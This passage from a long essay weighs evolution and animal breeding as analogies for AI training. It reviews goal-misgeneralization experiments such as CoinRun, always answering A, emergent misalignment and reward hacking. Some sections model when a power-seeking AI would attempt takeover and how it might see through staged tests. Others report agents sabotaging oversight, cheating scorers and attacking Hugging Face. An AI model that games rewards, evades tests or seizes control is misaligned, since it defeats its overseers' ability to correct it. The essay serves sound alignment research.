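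The claim about genomes is plausible for fitness but too strong for abstract goals in general. People nearly everywhere come to want respect and fair treatment, although no sense organ detects either. One participant in the discussion of Pope's argument points out that blind people get none of the rewards that depend on sight but don't seem to care any less about others. Evidently, genes can lead a learning brain to some fairly abstract goals in more than one way. Fitness is different because a forager could not see it, but could see who was respected and who was treated unfairly.

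Pope's argument explains why people don't want fitness, and that explanation doesn't apply to a network that has read about its developers' aims. But the argument doesn't show whether training will attach the network's goals to the right concept. Another reader asked Pope how developers could align AI with doing what is right when even philosophers dispute what that means, and in that case it isn't clear which concept would be the right one.

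At the time, Pope thought expectations about AI should rest about 60% on evidence about how individual people acquire values, 4% on evidence about the relation between evolution and human values, and 36% on everything else, including economics and machine learning. He argued that each of billions of people is a separate case that researchers can observe and even experiment on, while the human species evolved only once. The percentages were rough guesses, and he later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

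### A fresh brain in each environment

In *My objections to We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Pope argues that the human case makes AI look less predictable than it is. Writers who use the case often treat forager life as training and modern life as the distribution shift that followed. Pope objects that a person born today was never trained in the ancestral environment. Their brain started learning in the modern one, so comparing them with a forager means comparing two separate training runs. Two systems trained on different data will usually differ more than one system does when its circumstances change.

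Pope gives the example of ice cream, which people crave only after tasting it and finding it rewarding. He concludes that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. He adds that this isn't easy, because developers often use another trained network to assign the rewards and don't know exactly what it rewards.

In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes often about AI, argues that if people are fresh copies, their goals depend entirely on the details of what they learn from and under what conditions. Developers keep training new systems on new data with new methods, so he sees no reason why the results should be more reassuring.

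He is right that the argument doesn't make alignment easy, but Pope mainly needs the narrower conclusion that a difference between two generations doesn't measure how much one trained system will change when its surroundings do.

### Why human abilities leapt ahead

The gap between the two levels also matters for Soares's "sharp left turn", since he cites human history as a precedent for it. Pope (2023) replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that humans advanced so suddenly for a reason that does not apply to AI.

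Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one, assuming two updates a second and a generation of 20 years. In other animals, he says, what the brain has learned is lost at death, but people pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do (1.2 billion divided by 10,000 is 120,000). Human abilities grew explosively once people could pass on learning this way, although the brain itself had changed little.

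To repeat this, Pope argues, a developer would have to do three things:

1. deliberately build a learning process whose own training objective doesn't mention human values;
2. give that process about a billion times as much optimization as the process that designed it;
3. let it run without supervision or correction.

Developers had no reason to do so, because it wastes computing power. OpenAI, for example, tuned GPT-4 partly by experimenting on models that took 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power to train. Pope doubts that all this tuning used as much computing power as the final training run. He also cites a method for training a network to learn quickly, in which the inner learning process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance.

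Mowshowitz thinks the three conditions are much too strict. In his view, the inner process only has to be better at the relevant kind of learning, and the outer process too weak to control it. Nobody has to build the inner process deliberately, and the ratio doesn't have to be in the billions. He notes that selection did have some control over culture. For example, religious communities that forbade members to have children stayed small. But selection controlled culture better when culture changed slowly.

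Pope's essay describes two ways AI could still advance very fast, by contributing to AI research or by gathering new training data for itself. Mowshowitz thinks both closely resemble people teaching one another. Pope sees some similarity but expects a smaller jump, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many thousands of times faster than the one before.

Mowshowitz and Pope also disagree about whether the human leap is evidence about AI at all. Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress and people mostly pursued fitness, we would surely worry less about AI, so what actually happened should make us worry more. In a comment on the response, Pope says that human evolution would have produced a leap whether or not learning systems generally tend to leap, so observing one is not evidence for or against that tendency.

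Mowshowitz and Pope can both have a point. Suppose we start with even odds that such a tendency exists, and that the chance of a human leap was 90% if it does and 80% if it doesn't. Seeing the leap should raise our probability of a tendency from 50% to about 53%, while seeing no leap would have lowered it to 33%. On these numbers, the leap is evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but very weak evidence, as Pope's explanation implies. Their disagreement is about the 80% figure, which depends on whether Pope has explained the leap correctly.

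### Did culture work as Pope describes?

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, doubts that he has. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023) points out that many animals pass things on without genes. Parents teach their young or let them imitate, mothers affect their offspring through hormones before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when the animal performs an action and when it watches another do the same, and which make up about 10% of neurons in some parts of the brain. If passing on what they had learned was so valuable and so many animals had the means, it is surprising that they left most of the benefit unused.

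Kulveit suggests that culture started a second evolutionary process. People copied ideas and techniques from one another, and once each copy led on average to more than one new copy, these ideas and techniques could spread and improve. Through this process, people then discovered fire, trade and better ways to communicate. He imagines a world in which reciting a particular string of 128 bits works as a magic spell that raises a person's fitness by 50%. People there could have had more than enough capacity to pass the string on long before anyone happened to find it. If human history was like that, we can't rule out similar sudden discoveries by AI.

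One commenter answers that teaching by imitation can't convey much general knowledge without language, so animals may have lacked the means to pass it on. Another notes that modern humans appeared about 300,000 years ago, while farming and cities are only about 12,000 years old. People presumably had language for most of the time in between, which fits badly with the idea that a new channel for learning was enough by itself.

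Kulveit's criticism weakens Pope's claim to know why the leap happened, but it doesn't restore human evolution as strong evidence for a leap in AI. Kulveit is sceptical of drawing strong conclusions from human evolution in either direction.

Pope thinks AI already has what culture gave people, because training preserves what a network learns. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* disagreed in January 2025, arguing that the models then available could build on their own discoveries only within a single conversation or during training, which relied partly on existing human knowledge. If developers find a way for AI to keep accumulating knowledge on its own, it may still go through a transition like the human one. That transition would change the AI's abilities but would not by itself determine what it wants.

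### Evolution as the research field

A participant in one discussion of Pope's argument proposes that if learning within a lifetime corresponds to a training run, evolution may correspond to AI research as a whole. Researchers choose the network's architecture, training data and training objective, much as selection shaped the brain's way of learning and its rewards. The participant uses this comparison to distinguish two gaps.

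The first gap in people is between what they value and what would bring their brains the most reward. It corresponds to the gap between an AI's goals and its training objective. The second gap is between what people value and inclusive fitness, which corresponds to the gap between an AI's goals and what its designers intended. The human cases in earlier sections all concern the second gap, since they compare a desire with fitness.

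One way to examine the first gap is to ask whether people want reward itself. Pope imagines a button that directly stimulates the brain's reward circuits but also kills a family member the person loves. He expects most people to refuse to press it. A participant in another discussion points out that neuroscientists know how to stimulate these circuits and don't do it to themselves, though some could probably arrange it. People evidently value what reward has taught them to value, such as their families, rather than the activity of the circuits.

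Cocaine acts on the dopamine system more directly than any food does. Most people who have never taken it don't crave it, but some who try it come to neglect their work and even their children. A person's values can therefore stay far from what would maximise reward as long as they avoid a particular source of reward, and move closer after they experience it. The change is often incomplete, since many people with an addiction badly want to stop.

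If AI systems resemble people in this respect, what they want will depend on which sources of reward they find in training. A system that never discovers how to tamper with its own score may keep the goals it learned from ordinary tasks, while one that discovers this early and is rewarded for it may learn to want the score. The designers may not have intended either outcome. Even an AI that wanted exactly what its training objective measured would still be dangerous if the objective measured the wrong thing.

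The second gap may be smaller for AI than for people. The other participant in the discussion that introduced the two gaps argues that developers can specify their goals in much more detail than selection could, because they can choose both the training data and the reward for each action. Selection produced fairly simple reward circuits, and people then learned from whatever they encountered. Selection didn't correct misleading rewards during that learning, but developers can if they notice the problem in time.

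Pope also rejects this version of the analogy. In his comment on Mowshowitz's response, he says that people often try to rescue the comparison by likening programmers to evolution, although programmers choose training methods for quite different reasons. This is a good objection to using the analogy to predict what developers will do, but the distinction between the two gaps still holds. A designer can choose the wrong reward, and a learner can come to want something other than the reward, whatever the designer's reasons for choosing it.

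Pope also argues that calculating slopes gives developers better control over a system than judging only its results, even if they don't understand how the system works inside. If so, gradient descent is better than selection at narrowing the first gap. But developers can't use it to check whether they chose the right objective.

### What carries over to networks

A proxy and a distribution shift are enough to produce some features of the human cases. Sweetness went along with energy until chemists made sweeteners without calories, and sex went along with conception until people had contraception. The imaginary agent that goes to red things instead of doors has the same problem, though it has no genome, childhood or culture. Experiments are needed to show what trained networks do in such situations.

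Contraception is also the best answer to Pope's point about fresh brains. Women who grew up before 1960 formed their desires in a world without the pill, and many of them began taking it as adults. These were the same brains in changed conditions, rather than new brains that had learned different desires from childhood. The women also didn't need to be rewarded for taking the pill before they chose it, whereas people have to taste ice cream before they crave it. They understood what the pill would do and used it to get what they already wanted. A capable AI could still reason this way about an option it had never tried, even if its training never rewarded bad actions.

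Other features of human evolution depend more on the gap between genome and brain. Parents can love an unrelated baby partly because genes could shape parental love only through simple cues to kinship. Gradient descent isn't limited to cues that simple, so a network may learn a proxy that matches its target more closely, or one that people would find much harder to recognise. The spread of small families also depends on each generation learning anew from the people around it, so it is a poor guide to how a network will behave once its training has stopped.

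People have kept a dangerous taste for sugar partly because natural selection changes tastes so slowly. Developers can change an AI's training objective before the next run, so we can't use the human case to estimate how long an AI's mistaken goal would last. However, an AI that had escaped its developers' control might keep such a goal for as long as people have kept their taste for sugar.

Fitness is completely absent from human desires, and this feature of the human case depends most on the difference between natural selection and gradient descent. People learned about fitness only after selection had shaped their rewards, and learning about it didn't change those rewards. A network can learn what its developers want during training, which removes that obstacle. But gradient descent may then favour either a network that cares about the developers' aims or one that merely uses its knowledge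 of them to score well, as pupils do when they work out what a teacher likes to hear.

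## Selective breeding and developers who can look ahead

An animal breeder decides in advance what the animals should be like, tests them, and chooses which ones will have young. AI developers can do all of this too, so several critics of the argument from evolution think breeding is a better guide to AI than natural selection is. Natural selection has no aim and involves no tests of how a creature would behave in surroundings that don't exist yet. A liking for sex spread because it led to children at the time, long before the contraceptive pill existed.

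### The farm foxes

The best-known breeding experiment began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, Siberia, where the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev tried to domesticate foxes as people had once domesticated wolves. Lyudmila Trut, who soon became the experiment's lead researcher, described his reasoning in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Belyaev believed that tameness mattered more than any other quality when animals began to live among people. He expected that breeding for it would change the animals' hormones and brain chemistry, and that those changes might affect how their bodies developed. This could explain why domestic animals of many species have floppy ears and patchy coats, part of what biologists call the domestication syndrome.

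Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward* describes a pilot stage in which researchers tested about 100 silver foxes a year and bred about a dozen of the calmest. The main experiment started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms. In each generation, the team tested hundreds of foxes, for instance by putting a hand into the cage, and scored how tame they were. The team bred about the tamest tenth, selecting only by score and using a smaller share of the males than of the females. It didn't train the foxes because it wanted to be sure any tameness was inherited. It also moved embryos between tame and aggressive females, and the pups generally behaved like their genetic mothers.

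Trut's team called the tamest foxes the elite. They made up 2% of the sixth generation and later about 70%, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. If tameness followed a bell curve of constant width, the average rose by about 2.6 standard deviations, making a typical later fox tamer than 99.5% of the sixth generation.

Other traits changed too. The foxes' adrenal glands, which produce stress hormones, shrank over the generations, and their serotonin levels rose. The team saw patchy coats, floppy ears, shorter snouts, sturdier limbs and a longer breeding season. The tame foxes could follow a person's gaze as well as dogs do.

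*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020) challenged the usual account of these results. It traced Belyaev's foxes to eastern Canada, where fur farmers had bred foxes for decades, so the experiment did not start with wild animals. Some of the supposed side effects, such as white patches, may have been present in the farm foxes before the experiment began. The paper also questioned whether domestic animals share a single syndrome. *Why Are These Foxes Tame?* reported mixed reactions from other scientists.

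The main result still holds despite the criticism, since the share of elite foxes rose during the experiment, wherever the first ones came from. But the criticism makes the experiment weak evidence about how fast anyone could tame a wild species, and about how many unrelated traits change when a breeder selects for one.

The starting stock matters for AI too. Developers who train a language model to be helpful begin with a network that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. *More Was Possible*, Collier's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this counts against the book's expectation of alien values. Starting from human writing is some reassurance, but the network can also learn from the many liars and tyrants in it.

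### What developers can do that selection could not

The philosopher William MacAskill also reviewed the book in 2025. He thinks the comparison with evolution is a good way to explain that a system may not pursue what its developers trained it for once conditions change, but a bad way to judge how hard AI alignment is. In his view, the most basic difference is that evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would maximize fitness in new environments, while developers will be trying to do the equivalent.

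He lists four more specific differences. Developers can watch an AI in a very wide range of environments, including ones chosen to provoke bad behaviour. They can shape a single mind in detail throughout training, whereas evolution could only pick among minds that random genomes had built. They can use interpretability tools, which give a partial view of what happens inside a network. And they can steer training away from a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution rewarded intensely.

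Belyaev's team could test foxes and breed against aggression, but it could not adjust a particular fox's brain or read its intentions. Even with these limits, the team got what it selected for, and developers have more control than it had.

Suppose a breeder had wanted early humans to pursue inclusive fitness and had foreseen contraception. The breeder could have offered every generation a herb that prevents pregnancy and bred only from people who refused it. After enough generations, people might well have loathed the herb, but they could have loathed it the way many people loathe snakes, without caring any more about descendants than before. They might still have accepted a treatment that replaced their children's DNA, unless the breeder had foreseen that too.

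Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, has the same worry about AI. He agrees that foresight is an important advantage, but asks whether developers can train an AI to behave sensibly around technologies not yet invented. His example is a person whose mind runs on a computer and who has edited it to want only to earn money as an accountant. This person remembers eating and going for walks but no longer cares about either. Harms thinks that almost none of a language model's training covers how to treat such a being, just as evolution never selected foragers for responding sensibly to condoms.

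An AI may not need to have seen a case before to judge it well. People who have never thought about the accountant can still ask whether he is suffering, whether he chose freely and whether he could change back. A network that had learned to care about such questions could do the same. Harms accepts that sufficiently varied training might produce such a network, but doubts that AI companies will do it carefully enough. He wants developers to hold back some strange and difficult environments, test the finished system on them, and start from scratch if it fails. He predicts that the company that builds the first artificial general intelligence won't make this a priority.

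### Breeding for docility

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy because developers can deliberately shape what they train. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, he suggests animal breeding instead. He thinks that if people bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to let others correct them), the humans they bred would quite likely have both traits across the situations humans now face. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he expects it to hold up far beyond present human abilities. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records a similar view, that people could breed animals somewhat smarter than humans that were also friendly and docile.

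Docility is easier to breed for than a desire to spread one's genes, because a docile animal only has to accept being handled, while the other desire would have to be attached to an abstract concept. The foxes are evidence for this part of Christiano's argument. They are much weaker evidence for the rest, because nobody has bred an animal to be as clever as a person and checked whether it stayed docile.

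*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* develops the comparison with dogs, which have turned out well by the standard of what their breeders wanted. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and seeing a human face makes them release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most breeds that do attack come from dogs bred for aggression.

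But according to the essay, a superintelligent dog would probably not be safe. Dogs want affection, play and food from their owners. A dog with enough power might create ideal owners who never leave for work, and then neglect, alter or kill the real ones. On the first of the four questions, what exactly is desired, even a very good dog falls short of wanting human beings to flourish. The essay's response is that breeders could select for better goals while the dogs were becoming more intelligent.

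According to the essay, gradient descent should do better than breeding because it adjusts every parameter directly and because a network, unlike a dog's genome, can represent what people want from a companion.

The rewards people feel are largely fixed, and some encourage bad behaviour, since it can feel good to humiliate someone or get away with cheating. Developers can choose what to reward, but their choices can still be bad. The essay gives the example of a chatbot that learns to agree with a troubled user's delusions because its training rewarded it for being pleasant to talk to.

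### Traits nobody scored

A member of MIRI's staff, speaking only for himself, has answered the breeding argument with the example of tigers. Their bright orange coats work as camouflage because deer can't easily tell orange from green. Selection depended on what deer could see, so how the coat looked to an animal with better colour vision made no difference. He thinks training has the same weakness. Developers can shape whatever their tests detect, but everything else about the system can vary, and they may not notice until it matters.

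He adds that dog breeders start with a familiar animal and have still produced pugs and bulldogs that struggle to breathe. AI systems are much less familiar and could vary in many more ways.

The foxes are weaker evidence than the pug that selecting for one trait can change others. Their coats changed while the team scored only tameness, but if the white patches came from Canada, selection for tameness didn't create them. The smaller adrenal glands are better evidence, though a weaker stress response is to be expected in a calmer fox. The pug's breeders wanted a flat face, and the breathing trouble came with it. They could hear the trouble, so the problem was more that they didn't care enough than that they didn't notice.

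The staff member's argument also assumes that training is about equally likely to produce any internal design that passes the tests. A critic in the same discussion points out that this is wrong, because gradient descent strongly favours simple solutions. Developers can also provide billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which no dog breeder could do. On this view, developers should worry less about bizarre designs and more about whether the simplest solution to their examples is the one they intended. It may not be, since for the agent in the maze, "reach something red" was no more complicated than "reach a door".

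### What the book's argument needs

The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen thinks MacAskill misread the book. On Gillen's reading, the chapter's comparison with evolution and its examples from AI support only the modest claim that training conditions affect a system's preferences in complicated ways that nobody understands well, even within one training run. The book calls the odd effects "complications". Gillen takes this step to show only that aligning an AI requires competence.

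According to Gillen, the stronger conclusion depends on further premises. Some complications are hard to spot or hard to fix. Others may not affect behaviour until the AI has learned and deliberated a great deal, has reflected on itself and changed its own goals, or has built new AIs. Developers who can't remove all of these in time will fail, even if they handle the early ones well. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if every complication appeared early and had an easy solution, they would say only that everyone dies "if any fool builds it".

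One commenter objected that very few readers would take the book this way. He thought it was unfair to fault MacAskill for missing a distinction between a single training run and the whole development process, since the book doesn't draw it carefully either. He also thought the book should have explained what happens when developers examine a half-trained system and adjust the training. Gillen agreed that the book doesn't discuss this, but didn't think a book for the general public had to.

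*IABIED Book Review*, written for LessWrong, suggests that at least some readers noticed the other premises. It attributes the book's pessimism to the beliefs that human values are a tiny target, that present training methods aim badly, and that alignment has the features that make space probes and nuclear reactors hard to get right. It uses evolution to illustrate the second belief. But its author had already read a great deal about alignment, so the review is weak evidence about ordinary readers.

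Gillen's reading is the better one, because the comparison with evolution could not support the book's conclusion by itself. It also makes MacAskill's list more important, because the list includes ways to spot complications (varied testing and interpretability) and ways to fix them (detailed shaping and training away from a drive for power). By Gillen's account, the chapter gives a few examples to support the claim that complications are hard to spot, but does not support the claim that they are hard to fix.

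He answers that the strange language-model behaviour described in the book shows that present methods of finding and fixing problems don't work well. Collier draws a different lesson from one of the book's examples, Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. She pointed out in September 2025 that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and that open hostility like Sydney's had become extremely rare. That complication was visible early, and developers could largely fix it. Collier agrees that the same methods may not work on more capable systems, so the remaining dispute is about complications that appear late.

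### From few options to very many

Another commenter on Gillen's argument thinks breeding leaves out the most important part of the human case. Foragers had few ways to change their surroundings, but their descendants have many, including new ways to satisfy old desires. The commenter expects AI to go through the same change when it stops being a chatbot and gains the power to run its own technology or take control from people. Breeding involves no such change, since the tame foxes never gained any power over the people who bred them.

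The commenter also argues that developers can't test the change in advance. Handing over power gradually would be like testing a disloyal general by giving him one battalion at a time. Tricking the AI into believing it had a real chance to take over would be like trying to convince an ordinary person that he was emperor of the galaxy.

How much a trick reveals depends on how often it fools the AI. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that an AI would seize power if it could, and they stage 20 false opportunities. Suppose also that an AI that would seize power sees through each one 90% of the time and behaves well when it does. Its chance of passing all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so a clean record lowers the developers' estimate from 50% to about 11%. If the AI sees through 99% of the tests, it passes all of them 82% of the time, and the estimate falls only to 45%. These figures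 assume that each test fools the AI independently of the others. If the tests share a telltale sign that the AI has learned, 20 tests provide no more evidence than one.

Harms expects tests to become less informative because smarter systems are harder to fool. He adds that training an AI to behave well when it knows it is being tested is hardly better than training it to say that it would never kill anyone. The commenter is therefore right that staged opportunities can't prove an AI safe, though convincing ones can still expose an unsafe AI.

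Gradual handover also works better than the example of the general suggests, at least against some AIs. In the earlier calculation, an AI gained 10 units by seizing power, lost 20 if it failed, and lost another 3 because it disliked the act. It would wait until its chance of success exceeded about 77%, so its first attempt would probably succeed. Suppose it also expects developers to replace it if it waits, and counts that as a loss of 15. It then does better by trying when 10p − 20(1 − p) − 3 > −15, where p is its chance of success, so it will try once p exceeds about 27%. If its power grows in small steps, its first attempt will probably fail and warn the developers. But if its power grows in large steps, its chance of success may jump from 20%, when it would still wait, to 90%, when its first attempt would probably succeed.

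Collier also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the size of the steps. They write in their book that humanity gets only "one shot at the real test". Collier argues that this is true only if there is a sudden leap from systems much like today's to superintelligence. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, she says, developers can learn from each system before they build the next. Yudkowsky has told her that his arguments don't depend on a sudden leap. According to Harms, the book's answer is that a clever scheme for getting several tries must itself work on the first try.

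In a more practical scheme, from an earlier discussion of the evolution argument, developers use each AI to help train and test a slightly more capable one. The tester is never much less intelligent than the system it tests, and it can invent situations that people would not have thought of or could not have made convincing. Christiano's imagined breeding programme is similar in that the smartest friendly humans choose the next generation. The scheme's weakness is that a tester may share a flaw with the system it tests. A fox breeder could see that a fox was biting, but an AI with a slightly wrong goal might approve of a successor with the same goal.

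## What trained networks pursue when training goals misgeneralize

Researchers can now train a network on one goal, change the conditions and watch what it does. The 2026 post that defended the trait view of fitness argues that such results should replace the comparison with evolution. It allows that a broad analogy may have been part of a reasonable guess about AI in 2005, but argues that even poor evidence about trained systems now outweighs evolution, just as someone estimating the casualties of a particular war would give direct evidence about that war far more weight than figures for wars in general.

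One reader of the post replied that the central argument doesn't depend on evolution. We can't tell from low training error how a network achieves it, so we can't infer much about what the network will do in new conditions until we study it. On this view, the human case is one piece of evidence among several.

The human case is still worth keeping because no AI system has yet gone through a change in its options as great as the one that led human behavior away from fitness. Experiments on present systems can't show what such a change would do, but they are better evidence than the human case about how gradient descent turns a reward into a goal, because they use gradient descent.

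### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of misgeneralized goals. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes, but in training the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

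The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with a moved coin. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. Most of the agent's successes were probably accidents, because the coin often lay in its path. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their own method and scored the game differently from the original team, so their figures are useful only for comparing the trained agent with the crude program.

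An agent that runs to the end of a level could be aiming for the wall there or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the system also contained a second network, called the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the agent's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent had learned to go right while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, so the system as a whole had no single goal.

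The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses CoinRun to explain goal misgeneralisation, which it distinguishes from goal misspecification, where developers give the system an imperfect proxy. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were right, without making them right more often. These are the two gaps described earlier, between a system's goal and its reward, and between its goal and what its designers meant. In CoinRun the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. Running right matched both the reward and the designers' intent perfectly in training, but matched neither closely after the coin was moved.

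The failure is easy to reduce if one knows about it. The agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. If an agent that only runs right misses 45% of moved coins, it loses the reward in 0.02 × 0.45, or about 0.9%, of those training levels. That small loss was enough to make many agents pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level also worked, and the agent then found coins anywhere. But the researchers could add the right levels only because they knew which two goals to separate.

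Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments more closely resembles the taste for sugar. An agent earned a reward for every chest it opened, and each chest took one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting them was always useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. As with sugar, pursuing a means to the reward without limit had done no harm while that means was scarce.

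### Preferences nobody trained

A misgeneralized goal can be part of a wider pattern. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with another object. They tested each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 276 pairs of objects included colours and shapes that no agent had met in training.

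The agents' choices between two objects were fairly consistent, although training had never rewarded such a choice. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the agent should choose an object scoring one point more than another 73% of the time, and one scoring two points more 88% of the time. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter 89.73% of the time.

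The agents mostly preferred objects that shared a feature with the one they had learned to reach, and shape usually mattered more than colour. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, colour mattered more than shape. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature an agent follows seems to depend on the details of the network and the images, much as the appeal of sucralose depends on the shape of a receptor.

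Agents also continued to value features of their first object after training on a second one. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned less about what was new in the second. Reversing the order of training could considerably change an agent's final preferences.

Brown and Young then built a simple model that predicted an agent's preferences well from its training history, even for kinds of training it had not covered before. This counts somewhat against the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that knowing how an AI was trained would not reveal what it would want. But Brown and Young fitted the model to the behaviour of similar agents in new mazes, whereas the book's aliens had to make their prediction about humans without having watched other species discover dessert.

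### Always answering A

Language models can learn a proxy as crude as running right. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A. Only correct answers earned a reward, but a model could earn it either by doing the maths or by choosing A.

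They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B model fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of its answers that were A rose from 26% to 94%. Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family kept most of their accuracy under the same reward. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Llama model is bigger than several models that did at least as well.

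Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning and then chose A anyway. Like the CoinRun agent, they had kept their skill but stopped using it for the intended purpose. An AI judge found this pattern in 66% of the answers from one three-billion-parameter Qwen model. A simpler check, which compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, found it in 19%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both methods put it below 6% after training with shuffled options.

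The researchers also gave the models a choice between a harmful action and honest work. The most susceptible model chose the harmful action 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. Swapping the options showed that the model was choosing by letter, at least on this prompt. Someone who had seen only the 84% result might have concluded that maths training had made it malicious.

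The rule "answer A" matched the training signal on every example but had nothing to do with what the designers wanted. It may be too simple to call a goal, because the model doesn't overcome any obstacles to choose A, unlike the CoinRun agent, which overcomes obstacles to reach the right side of the level. But the rule was hard to remove. After further training with shuffled options, two of the three runs of one small Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of general-knowledge questions.

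### From bad advice to villainy

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a much less obvious kind of generalization when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of insecure computer code. After this further training on a narrow set of examples, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

A team at OpenAI examined the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, and good advice from the same fields had none.

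Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced the result in four openly available models by training them on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. An AI judge rated between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on harmless advice from the same fields. The exact percentages depend partly on the threshold the researchers chose for counting an answer as misaligned.

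To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features. One feature became more active after training on the bad advice. It normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in the original model, the model began to give malicious answers. When they weakened it in the misaligned models, the malicious answers largely disappeared.

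The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict words in text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so when the model is trained on bad advice, gradient descent can reduce its error by strengthening such a character. The model then shows that character's other behaviour too. The same thing happened when the researchers trained a model only by rewarding it for bad answers. A reward conveys far less information than a written example, which suggests that the reward activated something the model had already learned.

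Training never scored robbing a bank, so this behaviour is not close to the training signal. Nor is it close to what a developer who unknowingly used faulty car advice would have wanted. It is, however, familiar from crime novels. It also differs from the human cases, in which a desire kept its object but stopped serving fitness, because here narrow training brought out a whole set of motives.

Unlike the habit of answering A, the effect was easy to reverse. A few hundred examples of good behaviour suppressed it, even when they came from a different field, such as health advice for a model trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may not be so easy to reverse.

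### Wanting to know the score

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Developers can reward this kind of cheating by mistake, so it is a more natural experiment than deliberately training a network on bad advice.

Wang and colleagues examined models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models scored 0% on the main test for emergent misalignment, but they deceived people more often, made more things up and were more likely to sabotage oversight. Vetter and colleagues, however, cite several studies, including one by MacDiarmid and colleagues from 2025, in which reinforcement learning with badly chosen rewards produced emergent misalignment. Learning to cheat therefore seems to lead to broader misalignment in some training set-ups than in others.

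*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of simple grid-based games for language models and found that further reinforcement learning on the same reward did not correct the agents' pursuit of proxy rewards. This is expected, because the reward itself reinforces the proxy behaviour. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct, and training on more varied levels solved the problem.

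In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test that was not designed as an experiment on goals attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse it, a weakness METR acknowledges.

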